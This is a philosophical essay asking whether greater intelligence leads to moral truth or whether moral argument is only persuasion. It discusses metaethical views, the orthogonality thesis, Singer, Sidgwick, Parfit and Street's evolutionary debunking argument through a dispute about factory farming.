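# Does Greater Intelligence Bring Us Closer to Moral Truth, or Is Moral Argument Only Persuasion?

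## What is being asked, and the main views of moral truth

Whether greater intelligence brings anyone closer to moral truth is a question in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims mean, whether any of them are true, and how people could know it. Some philosophers treat moral thinking as a form of inquiry and expect better reasoners to do better at it, as they do in geology or law. Others reply that moral argument works by changing people's values, and that there is no moral truth for an intelligent person to get closer to. Psychologists have studied parts of the question with tests and experiments. More recently, writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have asked whether a machine that reasoned better than people would also be better at telling right from wrong.

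An ordinary dispute shows how much the question involves. Maya and Tom disagree about factory farming, which means raising animals for food indoors, in large numbers and close confinement. Maya thinks it is wrong. Tom thinks it is acceptable because he believes that chickens and pigs feel very little and that people on low incomes need cheap meat.

Some of this is a matter of fact, such as what a pig feels and what would happen to food prices if the sheds closed. More intelligent people, who learn fast and spot weak inferences, should on average get these facts right more often. But intelligence can fail to help even here, since Tom may use his to find flaws in every study that suggests he should change what he eats. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, which means reasoning that serves a conclusion the reasoner already wants.

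Suppose Tom looks into it honestly and ends up agreeing with Maya on every fact. He may then decide that factory farming is wrong. But he may also accept that the animals suffer and say that their suffering counts for little beside affordable food for people. It isn't obvious that any further fact about pigs would refute him. Moving from factual beliefs to true moral beliefs is therefore a separate step, and it raises a question that the facts about pigs did not, which is whether anything exists that could make Tom's moral belief true.

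Or Tom may sincerely conclude that factory farming is wrong but keep buying the same chicken. In that case, his moral belief has not changed his behavior.

Anyone who expects a more intelligent being to behave better needs all three links to hold, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the next. Suppose a survey found that people with high scores on cognitive tests condemn factory farming more often than people with low scores. This would show that the two groups differ, but to conclude that the high scorers are closer to the truth, a reader would need an independent way of telling what the truth is.

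### Intelligence, wisdom and moral sensitivity

Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, observe that a widely accepted definition of human intelligence has been hard to reach, and that the study of AI has the same problem. *Mainstream Science on Intelligence*, an editorial whose 52 signatories include many psychologists, describes intelligence as a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas and learning quickly, and that is more than book learning or skill at taking tests. Studies of people nonetheless measure it with test scores. Most scores lie near the average of 100, and about 3 per cent of Americans score above 130, so these studies compare people within a fairly narrow range. Their findings may not apply to a reasoner far outside it.

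Writers on AI needed a definition of intelligence that would also fit machines. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) recounts that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter examined more than 70 existing definitions and proposed that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Goals recur throughout the AI researchers' entries in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007). *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* argues that a definition should include goals because the intelligence of an agent without any would have no observable consequences. Pei Wang instead defines intelligence as the degree to which a system adapts to its environment when its knowledge and resources are insufficient. Neither definition requires a system's goals to be worth having.

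The choice of definition can settle the question in advance. Moral problems involve complicated ideas, so on the psychologists' definition we would expect intelligence to affect how people handle them. The goal-reaching definition gives no reason to expect this. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* describes intelligence in this sense as an ability that places no constraints on what the goals are. Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, depends on this definition. People who disagree about whether intelligence leads to morality may therefore be using the word "intelligence" differently.

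*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) distinguishes wisdom from intelligence. Intelligence is the ability to find the best way to reach a given goal, while wisdom includes asking whether the goal is a good one. An intelligent manager of a poultry company finds the cheapest way to produce a kilo of meat, and a wise one also asks whether the company should be pursuing cheaper meat. The paper considers the objection that wisdom is only intelligence with more computing power and better data, and answers that if intelligence implied wisdom, the orthogonality thesis would be false. That answer will not persuade people who expect sufficiently intelligent beings to question their goals, because they already doubt the thesis. It is harder to dispute the paper's observation that intelligence has benchmarks, while the evidence about wisdom comes at best from individual cases.

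Moral sensitivity, by contrast, is the readiness to notice that a situation raises a moral question. Tom might reason very well about animal suffering once Maya mentions it, yet never have thought of it in twenty years of buying chicken. Someone else might be troubled at the first sight of a crowded shed but unable to explain coherently why.

### The main views of moral truth

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks or feels about them. On this view, if factory farming is wrong, it would still be wrong even if everyone came to approve of it. Realists disagree about what kind of facts moral facts are. Naturalists think they are among the facts that observation and science can discover, such as facts about what makes a creature's life go well or badly. Non-naturalists think the wrongness of a practice is a further fact beyond the suffering it causes.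 They think nobody could discover this fact by observation alone, and they usually appeal to reason or intuition instead.

Constructivists also accept that there are moral truths, but they take these to be whatever follows from the standpoint of a suitable reasoner or procedure. For example, the true moral rules might be those people would agree to if none of them knew what position in society they would occupy. The result depends heavily on how the constructivist sets up the procedure. Tom's case, for instance, looks much weaker if the people choosing must allow for the possibility of being a pig. Because constructivism makes moral truth depend on what some reasoner would accept, many philosophers class it as a kind of moral anti-realism, although some constructivists would resist the label.

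Relativists hold that a moral claim is true or false only relative to a standard, usually that of a society or an individual. Factory farming could be permissible by the standards of Tom's community and wrong by those of Maya's, with no higher standard for deciding between them.

Error theorists agree with realists that moral statements are meant to describe moral facts. But they think there are no such facts, so all moral statements are untrue. On this view, "Factory farming is wrong" is untrue, but so is the claim that Tom has a moral right to cheap chicken.

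Expressivists hold that moral statements express attitudes such as approval or disapproval rather than describe moral facts. On this view, calling factory farming wrong is more like booing it than reporting something about it. It also differs from saying "I disapprove of factory farming," which is a factual claim about the speaker. If Maya says that, Tom can agree that she disapproves without changing his own view of factory farming. A. J. Ayer and C. L. Stevenson defended the early form of expressivism, called emotivism. Simon Blackburn's later version, quasi-realism, tries to justify talk of moral truth and error while remaining expressivist.

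These views give different senses to the phrase "closer to moral truth", and so different jobs to intelligence.

| View | What "closer to moral truth" could mean | Could intelligence help? |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalist realism | Having beliefs that fit the natural facts in which right and wrong consist | Yes, much as in any empirical inquiry, though someone must first work out which natural facts are the moral ones |
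| Non-naturalist realism | Having beliefs that fit moral facts of a distinct kind | Yes, if reason or intuition gives access to those facts; critics doubt that it does |
| Constructivism | Having beliefs that fit what the suitable reasoner or procedure would yield | Yes, most plainly where the procedure consists of reasoning; less if the outcome depends on the values a reasoner starts with |
| Relativism | Having beliefs that fit the standards of one's own society or outlook | Partly: it helps people see what their standards imply, and cannot show that one set of standards is truer than another |
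| Error theory | Only giving up false moral beliefs | It might help people discover the error; there are no moral facts beyond that to find |
| Expressivism | For emotivists, little or nothing; for quasi-realists, having attitudes that would survive improvement by standards we endorse | It helps with the facts and with consistency; whether that amounts to getting nearer the truth is in dispute |

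Intelligence can help on every view in the table, because each view leaves room for factual mistakes. Maya could correct Tom's belief that pigs feel very little whether she is a realist or an emotivist. So agreement among intelligent people is weak evidence for realism. If intelligent, well-informed people did come to agree in condemning factory farming, a realist could say that they had found the truth, but an expressivist could say that people with similar sympathies tend to form similar attitudes once they have the same facts.

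### Three claims about persuasion

The remark that moral argument is "really about persuasion" can express any of three claims. The meaning claim is that people use words such as "wrong" to express attitudes and to invite others to share them, an idea on which Stevenson built his theory of ethics. The causal claim is a psychological one, that people change their moral views mostly because of feeling, loyalty or the company they keep, and that the quality of the reasons has little effect. The purpose claim is that people argue to win the other side over, not to find out what is right.

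The meaning claim implies neither the causal claim nor the purpose claim, though the three are easy to confuse. Suppose Maya's "wrong" only expresses disapproval. Tom may still change his mind only because she showed him good evidence about pigs and pointed out that he would never treat his dog that way. Maya, for her part, may be arguing to test her own disapproval, ready to drop it if Tom has a good reply.

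Suppose the causal claim is true, and Tom changes his mind only because a film clip upset him. "Factory farming is wrong" could still state a fact. Many smokers came to believe smoking was dangerous because a photograph frightened them, and smoking does cause cancer. Tom's reaction also wouldn't show what Maya was trying to do. She may have spent the evening presenting evidence in good faith without changing his mind before he saw the clip.

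Even if the purpose of moral argument is to persuade, that doesn't settle whether moral claims can be true. A barrister may want a verdict whether or not it is correct, but "the defendant was in the house" is still true or false. Wanting to persuade people also doesn't determine which methods work. A campaigner who cares only about converts might find that careful evidence wins more of them than slogans do.

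The three claims therefore have different implications for moral truth. The meaning claim bears directly on whether there are moral facts for moral statements to describe, although error theorists reject the claim and still say there are none. If experiments support the causal claim, there is less reason to hope that argument leads people towards moral truth, supposing there is any. The purpose claim is the least threatening, because scientists also like to win arguments, and this doesn't show that chemistry has no facts to study.

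### How philosophers divide

The 2020 PhilPapers Survey asked academic philosophers to choose between moral realism and moral anti-realism. According to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 62.07 per cent of the 1,719 who answered the question accept or lean towards realism, 26.12 per cent favour anti-realism, and 12.68 per cent gave some other answer. (The shares add up to slightly more than 100 because respondents could endorse more than one answer.) For specialists in metaethics, Dung gives 65.35 per cent realist, 25.88 per cent anti-realist and 11.40 per cent other. Realism has a clear majority in both groups, and its share is only about three points higher among the specialists.

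The answers of 1,024 respondents to a more detailed question make the majority look less uniform. Naturalist realism drew 31.64 per cent, non-naturalism 26.56, constructivism 20.80, expressivism 10.64 and error theory 5.27. The two realist options together come to 58.2 per cent at most, about four points below the share who called themselves realists on the simpler question. The gap may exist because fewer people answered the detailed question, or because some constructivists think of themselves as realists. In the forum comment *I think there’s enormous variation in what people mean by “moral realism”*, a researcher who has collected evidence on how lay people interpret questions about metaethics is confident that philosophers also interpret the survey's questions in different ways from one another, but doubts that the differences are radical.

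There are other reasons not to treat the survey result as settling the question. Of the 7,685 philosophers in the target population, 1,785 completed the survey, and its questions came largely from the English-speaking analytic tradition. Specialists may also enter a field because of what they already believe. Among philosophers of religion who gave a definite answer, 78 per cent were theists, compared with 17 per cent of other philosophers, but few atheists would consider that a reason to believe in God.

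Citing the realist majority among metaethicists as evidence for realism is also circular. The majority is evidence only if able people who think hard about the nature of morality tend towards the truth about it, and anyone unsure whether intelligence leads to moral truth has reason to be unsure of that too.

Even if the majority who favour realism are right, that would not settle Maya and Tom's argument. PhilPeople reports that, when asked what it is permissible to eat in ordinary circumstances, 48.02 per cent of respondents accept or lean towards allowing both meat and other animal products, 26.47 per cent towards allowing only the other products, and 18.37 per cent towards allowing neither.

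## The argument that a better reasoner would judge morality better

The case for expecting better reasoners to be better judges of right and wrong has four premises:

1. There are moral truths.
2. Reasoning can discover at least some of them.
3. More intelligent beings reason better in general.
4. Moral reasoning is no exception.

Therefore, other things being equal, a more intelligent being will have more accurate moral beliefs. (Whether such a being would act on them is a separate question.)

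Error theorists and emotivists reject premise 1. Constructivists and relativists can accept it in their own sense of "truth". Sentimentalists such as David Hume oppose premise 2 because they hold that moral distinctions come from feeling, so someone with no sympathy could reason perfectly and still see nothing wrong with cruelty. Other critics of premise 2 think evolution gave us our moral beliefs for reasons unconnected with their truth. Premise 3 is hard to deny if intelligence means a general ability to reason, but it needs defending if intelligence means skill at reaching goals.

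The remaining claim is that morality is no exception. *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false*, a forum post, argues that because intelligence leads to true beliefs and moral facts are part of reality, intelligence leads to true moral beliefs. This doesn't follow, because intelligent people might know more overall without knowing more about every subject. Few of us would expect them to know more about last week's football results, for example. One reader also replied that intelligence might have a real but weak effect on moral belief, with other influences counteracting it.

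### What intelligence adds to a moral dispute

In *Moral Experts* (1972), the philosopher Peter Singer listed things he would need to know to decide whether eating meat is right. They included how much animals can suffer, how farmers rear and slaughter them, how a vegetarian diet affects health, and whether the world would have more or less food if people gave up meat. An intelligent person has an advantage in finding out all of these things.

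She should also be better at working out consequences. Suppose Maya persuades Tom to give up beef for the animals' sake, and he eats chicken instead. A chicken is much smaller than a cow, so Tom will now eat many more animals a year.

Intelligence also helps people spot bad inferences. Singer (1981) claimed in *The Expanding Circle* that feeding grain to animals wastes up to 95 per cent of its food value. If Maya took this to refute Tom's point about people on low incomes, a careful reasoner would notice that it doesn't show what those people would eat, or what they would pay for it, if the sheds closed. The same reasoner would notice that Tom's remark that pigs have never built a city has no bearing on whether confinement hurts them.

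Reasoning can also expose inconsistencies in someone's moral views. Suppose Tom accepts how farmers treat pigs but would never treat his dog that way. If he can find no relevant difference between the two animals, he can't consistently keep both views. He could decide that pigs deserve better or that he has been sentimental about his dog, and logic alone doesn't determine which view he should drop.

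Singer added that he would have to watch for bias, since he might want to go on eating meat. More intelligence may not help with this, because people also use it to defend conclusions they want to reach.

Tom could do all of this well and still give a pig's suffering little weight. Reasoning would change that only if it could correct the values people start with, as well as the conclusions they draw from those values.

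### The escalator of reason and Sidgwick's axioms

Singer thinks reasoning can lead people to moral conclusions they didn't expect. He compares it to an escalator whose top is out of sight, because people who start reasoning can't choose in advance where they will end up. For example, the people who first kept count by cutting notches in sticks had no idea that counting would lead to prime numbers and calculus.

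In Singer's account, ethics began with social animals that helped their relatives and returned favours. Once our ancestors could talk, they could ask each other for reasons. A woman who says she may take other people's nuts, but nobody may take hers, has to explain the difference. "It benefits me" won't satisfy the rest of the group. She might say she deserves more because she is a great warrior, but then she has to accept a smaller share when her fighting skills decline.

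People from different groups can make the same demand of each other. If "because it is me" is a bad reason within a tribe, "because it is my tribe" seems no better between tribes. Singer thinks stopping at our own species is equally arbitrary. He would include all creatures that can feel, but not trees, because when he tries to imagine being a tree, he finds nothing to imagine. He admits that his story about early humans is partly speculation, since fossils don't record what they thought.

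This is a problem for Tom if his only reason for discounting pigs is that they aren't human. But he might say instead that suffering matters less in any creature that cannot plan its future. That rule doesn't mention Tom, his tribe or his species. Many people would hate the implication that babies' suffering matters less, but Tom can apply the rule to everyone without contradicting himself.

Singer later found a similar gap in his own argument. In 1981 he had argued that equal consideration of everyone's interests was the only rational basis for ethics. He argued that any rival principle was either a preference, to be weighed along with other people's preferences, or a claim about objective values, which he found too mysterious to believe in. In an afterword to the 2011 edition he wrote, "I no longer believe that this argument succeeds." The statement that my interests matter no more than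 yours is already a moral claim, and if no moral claim can be true, then equal consideration is only a preference too. He also saw that someone could think it always wrong to push a stranger to his death, even to save several people, including himself, without giving himself any special importance. Singer now thought he needed the objective moral truth he had rejected in 1981.

He looked for it in the work of the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who examined a range of moral principles and thought that three of them were clear and certain:

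- Fairness: if an act is right for me and wrong for you, there must be some difference between our cases besides the fact that we are different people.
- Prudence: I should care about all parts of my conscious life impartially, and not value the future less merely because it comes later.
- Universal good: I should regard anyone else's good as much as my own, unless it is smaller when viewed impartially, or I am less able to know or achieve it.

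Sidgwick thought that people could see by reflection that certain abstract moral principles are true, much as they can see that the axioms of mathematics are true. If he was right, we might expect intelligence to help, since a person has to understand an abstract principle before she can see that it is true.

The fairness axiom isn't a problem for Tom, because he can point to plenty of differences between people and pigs. The universal good axiom is a problem for him if "anyone" includes pigs, but he and Maya disagree about whether it does.

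Egoism, the view that each person has most reason to pursue their own good, seemed to Sidgwick as credible as universal benevolence. He could not reconcile the two, and called the conflict the dualism of practical reason. De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, claim to resolve it in favour of impartiality. They think that evolution explains away the appeal of egoism but not that of benevolence, although *Evolution and impartiality* argues that their reasoning would also undermine the belief that suffering is bad. De Lazari-Radek and Singer add that if the impartial principle is true and reason alone can establish it, we should expect rational beings to converge on it.

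De Lazari-Radek and Singer find support for benevolence in Judaism, Christianity, Confucianism, Buddhism and Hinduism. Crisp (2025), in a paper also called *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, replies that these traditions mostly tie people's duties to their roles and to reciprocity, and that an egoist could quote them too, because they usually allow some self-love. He suspects that most rational people would also insist that we owe more to our own children than to strangers.

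Crisp does think that no reasonable person could deny a weaker principle, that if two options are otherwise alike, there is reason to choose the one that produces more happiness. He may well be right, but Tom and Maya's options differ in several ways. Crisp also says that agreement between the main moral theories looks as distant now as it did a century ago. A defender of convergence could say that philosophers need more time or more intelligence, but then we can't yet test the prediction that rational beings will agree.

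### Ideal observers and ideal agreement

Some philosophers define moral truth in terms of a perfect reasoner. In Roderick Firth's 1952 theory, to call an act wrong is roughly to say that any ideal observer would disapprove of it. An ideal observer knows all the non-moral facts and can vividly imagine everyone's experiences. It is also disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but otherwise a normal human being. Firth did not require it to know the moral facts, because that would have made his definition circular.

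A very intelligent person might resemble Firth's observer in knowledge and consistency, but she might be no more impartial than the rest of us and no better at imagining life as a pig. Critics also complain that nobody can work out how an all-knowing being would react. Two ideal observers might also react differently. Both could know exactly what a pig feels, yet one might care about it less than the other. On Firth's definition, it would then be untrue that factory farming is wrong, even though one observer was appalled by it.

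Michael Smith argues in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that we have reason to do what we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational. Being fully rational means having all the relevant true beliefs, no false ones, and desires that are as coherent and unified as we can make them. Smith thinks there are moral truths only if all fully rational people would want the same things done in the same circumstances. He expects that they would, partly because moral argument sometimes produces agreement, but he accepts that this remains to be shown.

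Tom's trouble with his dog suggests why people's desires might not converge. People can make their desires more coherent by dropping any of the conflicting ones. If Maya begins by caring about all suffering and Tom begins by caring mostly about people, each might become more coherent and they might end up further apart. Smith could reply that one of them must still be making a mistake. But he would have to say what the mistake was, and saying that Tom cares too little about pigs would assume that Maya is right.

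In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit held that moral truths don't depend on what anyone would want or agree to, but he thought agreement still mattered as evidence. He hoped that people would have similar moral beliefs if they knew all the relevant non-moral facts, used the same concepts, understood the arguments and were free of distorting influences. If they would not, he thought, it would be hard to believe that any of us could recognise moral truths.

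A lot depends on what counts as a distorting influence. If Tom works for a poultry company, we can see that his salary is one without deciding whether factory farming is wrong. But if we treat his lack of sympathy for pigs as a distortion, we guarantee that undistorted people will agree with Maya, so their agreement is no longer evidence that she is right.

### The comparison with mathematics

Nobody can see or measure wrongness itself, so it is unclear how reasoning could reveal it. Defenders of moral truth often reply that nobody can see or measure the number seven either. Singer tells the story of the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who came across one of Euclid's theorems in a library and swore that it was impossible. Hobbes read the proof, then the earlier proofs it relied on, until he reached axioms he could not reject and had to accept the theorem.

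Parfit offered an example from outside mathematics. When we know that an argument is valid and has true premises, we have decisive reason to accept its conclusion. According to Parfit, this is true, but not by definition, and no observation established it. If we can know by thinking what we have reason to believe, perhaps we can also know by thinking what we have reason to do.

These examples make premise 2 more plausible, but moral disputes differ from them in important ways. Hobbes changed his mind because he accepted Euclid's axioms, and when he tried to reason about politics in the same way, he found it much harder. Tom and Maya have no agreed axioms from which to work out how much a pig's suffering matters. Mathematicians sometimes lack agreed axioms too, but they can often work with more than one set. In the nineteenth century, geometers found that they could replace Euclid's assumption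 about parallel lines and get a different, equally consistent geometry. They could study both geometries, whereas a government has to choose between closing the sheds and leaving them open.

Another dispute is whether evolution shaped our mathematical and moral beliefs differently. Suppose a creature behind a bush sees one lion to its left and another to its right. If it believes that 1 + 1 = 0, it may walk out and be eaten. It seems that creatures who believed that 1 + 1 = 2 survived because their belief was true. Critics of moral realism say that moral beliefs are different, because believing that we should look after our children would have helped our ancestors spread their genes whether or not the belief was true.

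Justin Clarke-Doane disagrees about the lions. In *Debunking Arguments*, he explains that the creature survives because of a fact about lions: if exactly one lion is on the left, exactly one is on the right, and none is in both places, then there are exactly two. Logicians can express this using words such as "some", "not" and "the same as", without referring to numbers. The fact would hold even if numbers did not exist. So we can explain why the creature survived without assuming that "1 + 1 = 2" is a truth about numbers.

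Braddock, Mogensen and Sinnott-Armstrong object that a fact about lions can't explain why arithmetic is useful in general, for cliffs as well as lions. Clarke-Doane suggests a logical principle that covers every kind of thing, but concedes that many philosophers find our knowledge of such principles about as mysterious as our knowledge of arithmetic. He also suggests relying on a pattern of statements, with one instance for lions, another for cliffs and so on. That seems to me the kind of explanation biologists would want anyway, since each creature benefited from being right about particular lions and cliffs.

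Clarke-Doane argues in *Morality and Mathematics* that people who reject moral realism on evolutionary grounds are under pressure to reject realism about mathematics too. Moral realists may find this encouraging, because few people want to give up arithmetic, but a sceptic could accept the comparison and doubt realism about both. The comparison also doesn't support premise 4. We know that some people are better than others at mathematics because they produce proofs that other people can check, but moral philosophers have no method that settles disputes as reliably.

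### Deferring to a better judge

If the argument is right, we should perhaps sometimes take moral advice from more intelligent people, as we take medical advice from doctors. Singer wrote *Moral Experts* in reply to philosophers who denied that moral expertise exists. One of them, Gilbert Ryle, argued that knowing right from wrong involves caring about it, and that an honest man is therefore not an expert at anything. Singer agreed that caring is essential but denied that it is enough. If a wealthy man overpays you, for example, honesty favors telling him and charity favors giving the money to famine relief, so you have to think about which matters more.

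Singer concluded that someone who knows the moral concepts and arguments, and has plenty of time to think, should reach a soundly based conclusion more often than someone who doesn't. This claim is more modest than premise 4, because it depends on training and time, which a brilliant physicist may not have, and because a soundly based conclusion might still be false.

Alison Hills thinks there is something wrong with taking another person's word on a moral question, even when that person is right. In a 2009 paper she describes Eleanor, who enjoys meat but has realised that eating it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking about them, Eleanor asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Hills allows that Eleanor may now know this. But Eleanor doesn't understand why it is wrong, so she can't explain it or work out for herself what to think about leather.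 If she gives up meat, she also deserves less credit than someone who does so for the reasons that make eating it wrong.

This is a good reason for Eleanor to ask her friend to explain. It is a weaker reason to ignore the advice, because if her friend is right, the animals are better off when Eleanor follows it, even if she deserves little credit. The choice is hardest if the friend is so much more intelligent that Eleanor could never grasp the explanation. She would then have to rely either on her own understanding or on a judge who might be more accurate.

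In Hills's example, Eleanor knows that her friend is reliable, but it is hard to see how she could know this in real life. We can check a weather forecaster against the weather and an intelligence test against its answer key, but morality has no answer key that everyone in a dispute will accept.

If Eleanor picked the adviser who agrees with her most often, she would mostly hear her own opinions. Choosing the one with the highest IQ would assume what the argument was supposed to prove. She could ask moral philosophers, but they disagree about meat too. Crisp advises philosophers who disagree with their equals to suspend judgement and pay more attention to each other's positions. That may be good advice, but it doesn't help Eleanor work out who counts as an equal or a superior.

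She could also test people on easy cases. Someone who sees nothing wrong with torturing a child for fun is not a good moral judge. But almost everyone would pass that test, including Tom and Maya. In less extreme cases, an answer that sounds wrong to Eleanor might be a sign of better judgment than hers. Singer observes that three hundred years ago the idea of equal consideration for black people struck many as bizarre. A commenter on *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* suggests that if our moral beliefs are mistaken, the correct ones could look nearly arbitrary to us. Eleanor might then be unable to tell an adviser who understood morality far better than she did from one who was badly mistaken.

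In *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts*, Archard (2011) is sceptical about philosophers' expertise, but he rejects the argument that they must lack it because nobody can clearly identify the experts. He is right, because there could be excellent moral judges whom nobody has recognised, though anyone seeking moral advice would still need to know whom to ask.

Eleanor can check parts of her friend's advice. She can find out whether her friend is right about what pigs feel, look for mistakes in her friend's arguments, and see whether her friend lives by her own principles. If the friend does badly on these checks, Eleanor should probably ask someone else. Even if the friend does well, she might give a pig's suffering too much or too little weight, and Eleanor would have no independent way of finding out.

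## Whether reasoning can correct mistaken moral starting points

Some critics think reasoning cannot check the moral beliefs people start with, because it only works out what those beliefs imply. If the beliefs are mistaken, they argue, a cleverer reasoner will just follow the mistakes further.

Tom's inconsistency about pigs and his dog shows how this might happen. Suppose both animals in fact matter a great deal. Tom's concern for his dog is then the most accurate part of his outlook, but it conflicts with almost everything else he thinks about animals. If he were careless, he would leave the conflict alone, but if he were rigorous, he might decide that he had been sentimental and stop caring about the dog. His views would then be more consistent but less accurate, because he would be wrong about his dog as well as pigs.

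By noticing the inconsistency, he at least learns that he has made a mistake somewhere, and he might start caring about pigs instead. But his response will probably depend on which belief he holds more firmly, and people can hold false beliefs very firmly.

### Bias and noise

The objection relies on the distinction between random error, or noise, which scatters people's answers in all directions, and bias, which pushes them all the same way.

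Suppose we could score how much a pig's suffering matters from 0 to 100, where 0 means not at all and 100 means as much as the same suffering in a person. Suppose also that the true answer is 60 and that everyone shares a bias of minus 30. Their answers then centre on 30, and random error spreads them with a standard deviation of 20. These numbers are invented. The typical (root-mean-square) error is the square root of the bias squared plus the standard deviation squared, which here is the square root of 900 + 400, or about 36.

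| What reasoning does | Shared bias | Random error | Average answer | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −30 | 20 | 30 | about 36 |
| Cuts random error | −30 | 5 | 30 | about 30 |
| Halves the bias | −15 | 20 | 45 | 25 |
| Does both | −15 | 5 | 45 | about 16 |
| Cuts random error but deepens the bias | −40 | 5 | 20 | about 40 |

Cutting random error from 20 to 5 makes the reasoners agree closely, but their answers cluster around roughly 30, and their typical error falls only from about 36 to about 30. If reasoning also halves the bias, the error falls to about 16. If clever people instead use their intelligence to defend the bias and so deepen it, they end up agreeing closely but with a larger typical error than they started with.

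Their agreement would also mislead observers. About one person in fifteen gives an answer of 60 or more when random error is 20, but almost nobody does when it is 5, so a person who had found the truth would seem unreasonable.

Both sides can accept that intelligent people make fewer careless mistakes, though even philosophers' judgments about a case can change with its wording. The two sides disagree about whether reasoning also reduces bias. If it doesn't, better reasoners will agree more with one another without getting much closer to the truth, and the agreement that Smith and Parfit hoped for would not show that anyone was right.

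### Street's Darwinian dilemma

If people share a moral bias, evolution is a likely source of it. The philosopher Sharon Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that this is a serious problem for realists, both about morality and about value more generally. Her argument runs as follows:

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what human beings value.
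2. Realists must say either that this influence has no relation to the independent truths about value, or that it has one.
3. If it has none, most of our beliefs about value are probably mistaken.
4. If it has one, natural selection must have favoured ancestors who could grasp those truths, and this is a poor scientific explanation.
5. Realists therefore have no acceptable account of how our values relate to the truth.

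In support of the first step, Street notes that people nearly everywhere think they have reason to stay alive, to put their own children before strangers, and to return favours. Creatures with the opposite values would have walked off cliffs and attacked their young. Chimpanzees also seem to feel some pull towards helping those who have helped them. Street suggests that selection shaped simple tendencies to feel that certain responses are called for, and that these tendencies then influenced the beliefs people formed once they had language. She doesn't claim that anyone inherits a belief such as "one ought to return favours". If we had evolved more like lions, men might feel that killing another man's infants was sometimes right. She admits that the evolutionary details are speculative and presents her argument as conditional.

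The first option in the dilemma is to deny any relation between natural selection and moral truth. Street says that, on this view, letting selection shape our moral judgments is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer. The boat might get there, but only by luck, since the wind and tides are unrelated to where anyone wants to go.

A realist may reply that people can use reason to correct their values instead of simply accepting whatever they feel inclined to value, and that centuries of reflection have changed our moral beliefs a great deal. Street agrees that reflection has had a large influence, but she says people have to rely on some values to evaluate others. Someone who asks whether he is being fair to pigs, for example, uses his ideas about fairness, which have an evolutionary history too. If most of his values are mistaken, the ones he uses to correct the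 others are unreliable as well.

In terms of the illustration, she thinks reflection removes noise and leaves the bias. This holds only if the distortion is widespread. If selection distorted some of our values and left others roughly right, the sound ones could help us find the rest. Several of the replies below depend on this possibility.

On the second horn, selection led us towards the truth because our ancestors benefited from being able to see what they had reason to do. Street thinks there is a simpler explanation. A Venus flytrap closes on an insect because closing tends to feed the plant. Similarly, parents who felt that they should care for their children did so, and therefore left more descendants. The feeling would have had this effect whether or not it was true that they should.

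Street's explanation needs no independent moral truths, and it also accounts for some tendencies that many of us now reject, such as giving less weight to outsiders. A realist could hardly say that we evolved this tendency because outsiders really matter less. It is also much less clear how noticing an irreducible moral fact would help an animal survive than how noticing a predator would, since a moral fact can't physically harm the animal.

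Some realists still accept the second horn. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to it fail, and that our moral attitudes could have tracked moral facts. This seems most promising for naturalists. Suppose the goodness of returning favours consists in its keeping cooperation going. Our ancestors could have benefited from noticing what kept cooperation going. Street replies that we would still have to know that this is what goodness consists in, and that people work this out by relying on the moral judgements they already have. I think that is right, so the bias could reappear in the naturalist's choice of which natural facts to count as the moral ones.

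### Coherent eccentrics

Street's dilemma would be less troubling if all consistent sets of values were similar, because reflection would then lead everyone to roughly the same values. In later work she discusses "ideally coherent eccentrics", people with very strange values who make no mistake about the facts and never contradict themselves. One example, which she takes from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, is a version of the emperor Caligula who wants above all to make other people suffer. Showing him films of his victims won't change his mind, because he will enjoy them. Asking how he would like to be tortured won't help either, because he has never claimed that his principle treats everyone alike.

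Another example, from Parfit, is a man who doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. In *Two Dogmas of LessWrong*, a forum post defending moral realism, he chooses agony every Tuesday over a pinprick on Monday, knowing exactly how much the agony will hurt. The post argues that he is plainly making a mistake, and that only someone who believes in reasons independent of our desires can say so.

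An anti-realist might answer that the man goes wrong by choosing something he will regret. The post replies that he would regret the pinprick on every other day. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) reports Street's suggestion that if his preferences change at midnight, his earlier and later selves are effectively at war. We may be inclined to call him irrational partly because we picture one person with one set of concerns, while the example describes something closer to two people.

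Street accepts that Caligula would have no reason to stop torturing people. She adds that we find this hard to believe because we imagine a human being. Actual cruel people usually want things that conflict with their cruelty, such as affection or respect, and a mind in which nothing opposed torture would be more like an alien's. Our own values would also give us every reason to lock him up.

Realists can say that Caligula is consistent but wrong, as long as they agree with Street that consistency and complete factual knowledge are not enough to bring someone to the moral truth. They could add that a perfect reasoner would also see that torture is bad. But Caligula might do brilliantly on any test of planning or logic, so this extra ability would have to be something other than the intelligence psychologists measure. And if we define a perfect reasoner as one who sees that torture is bad,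 the claim is true only by definition.

### Explaining the match without a causal link

Many realists think that moral facts cause nothing, which makes it puzzling that our moral beliefs should match them. As Chappell explains in *Knowing What Matters*, critics argue that coherent moral outlooks vary widely and that the natural causes of our beliefs had nothing to do with which outlook is true, so it would be a striking coincidence if those causes had led us to the right one. In Bhogal's (2022) short version of the argument, if the most robust kind of realism makes the match a big coincidence, and we should avoid theories that lead to big coincidences, then we have reason to give up either that kind of realism or the belief that our moral beliefs match the truth.

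In a passage that *Two Dogmas of LessWrong* quotes, the philosopher David Enoch illustrates the puzzle by imagining Josh, who has many true beliefs about a distant village in Nepal. We would assume Josh had been there or had read something by someone who had. Moral facts can't influence our beliefs in this way if they cause nothing, and realists don't think our beliefs create moral facts.

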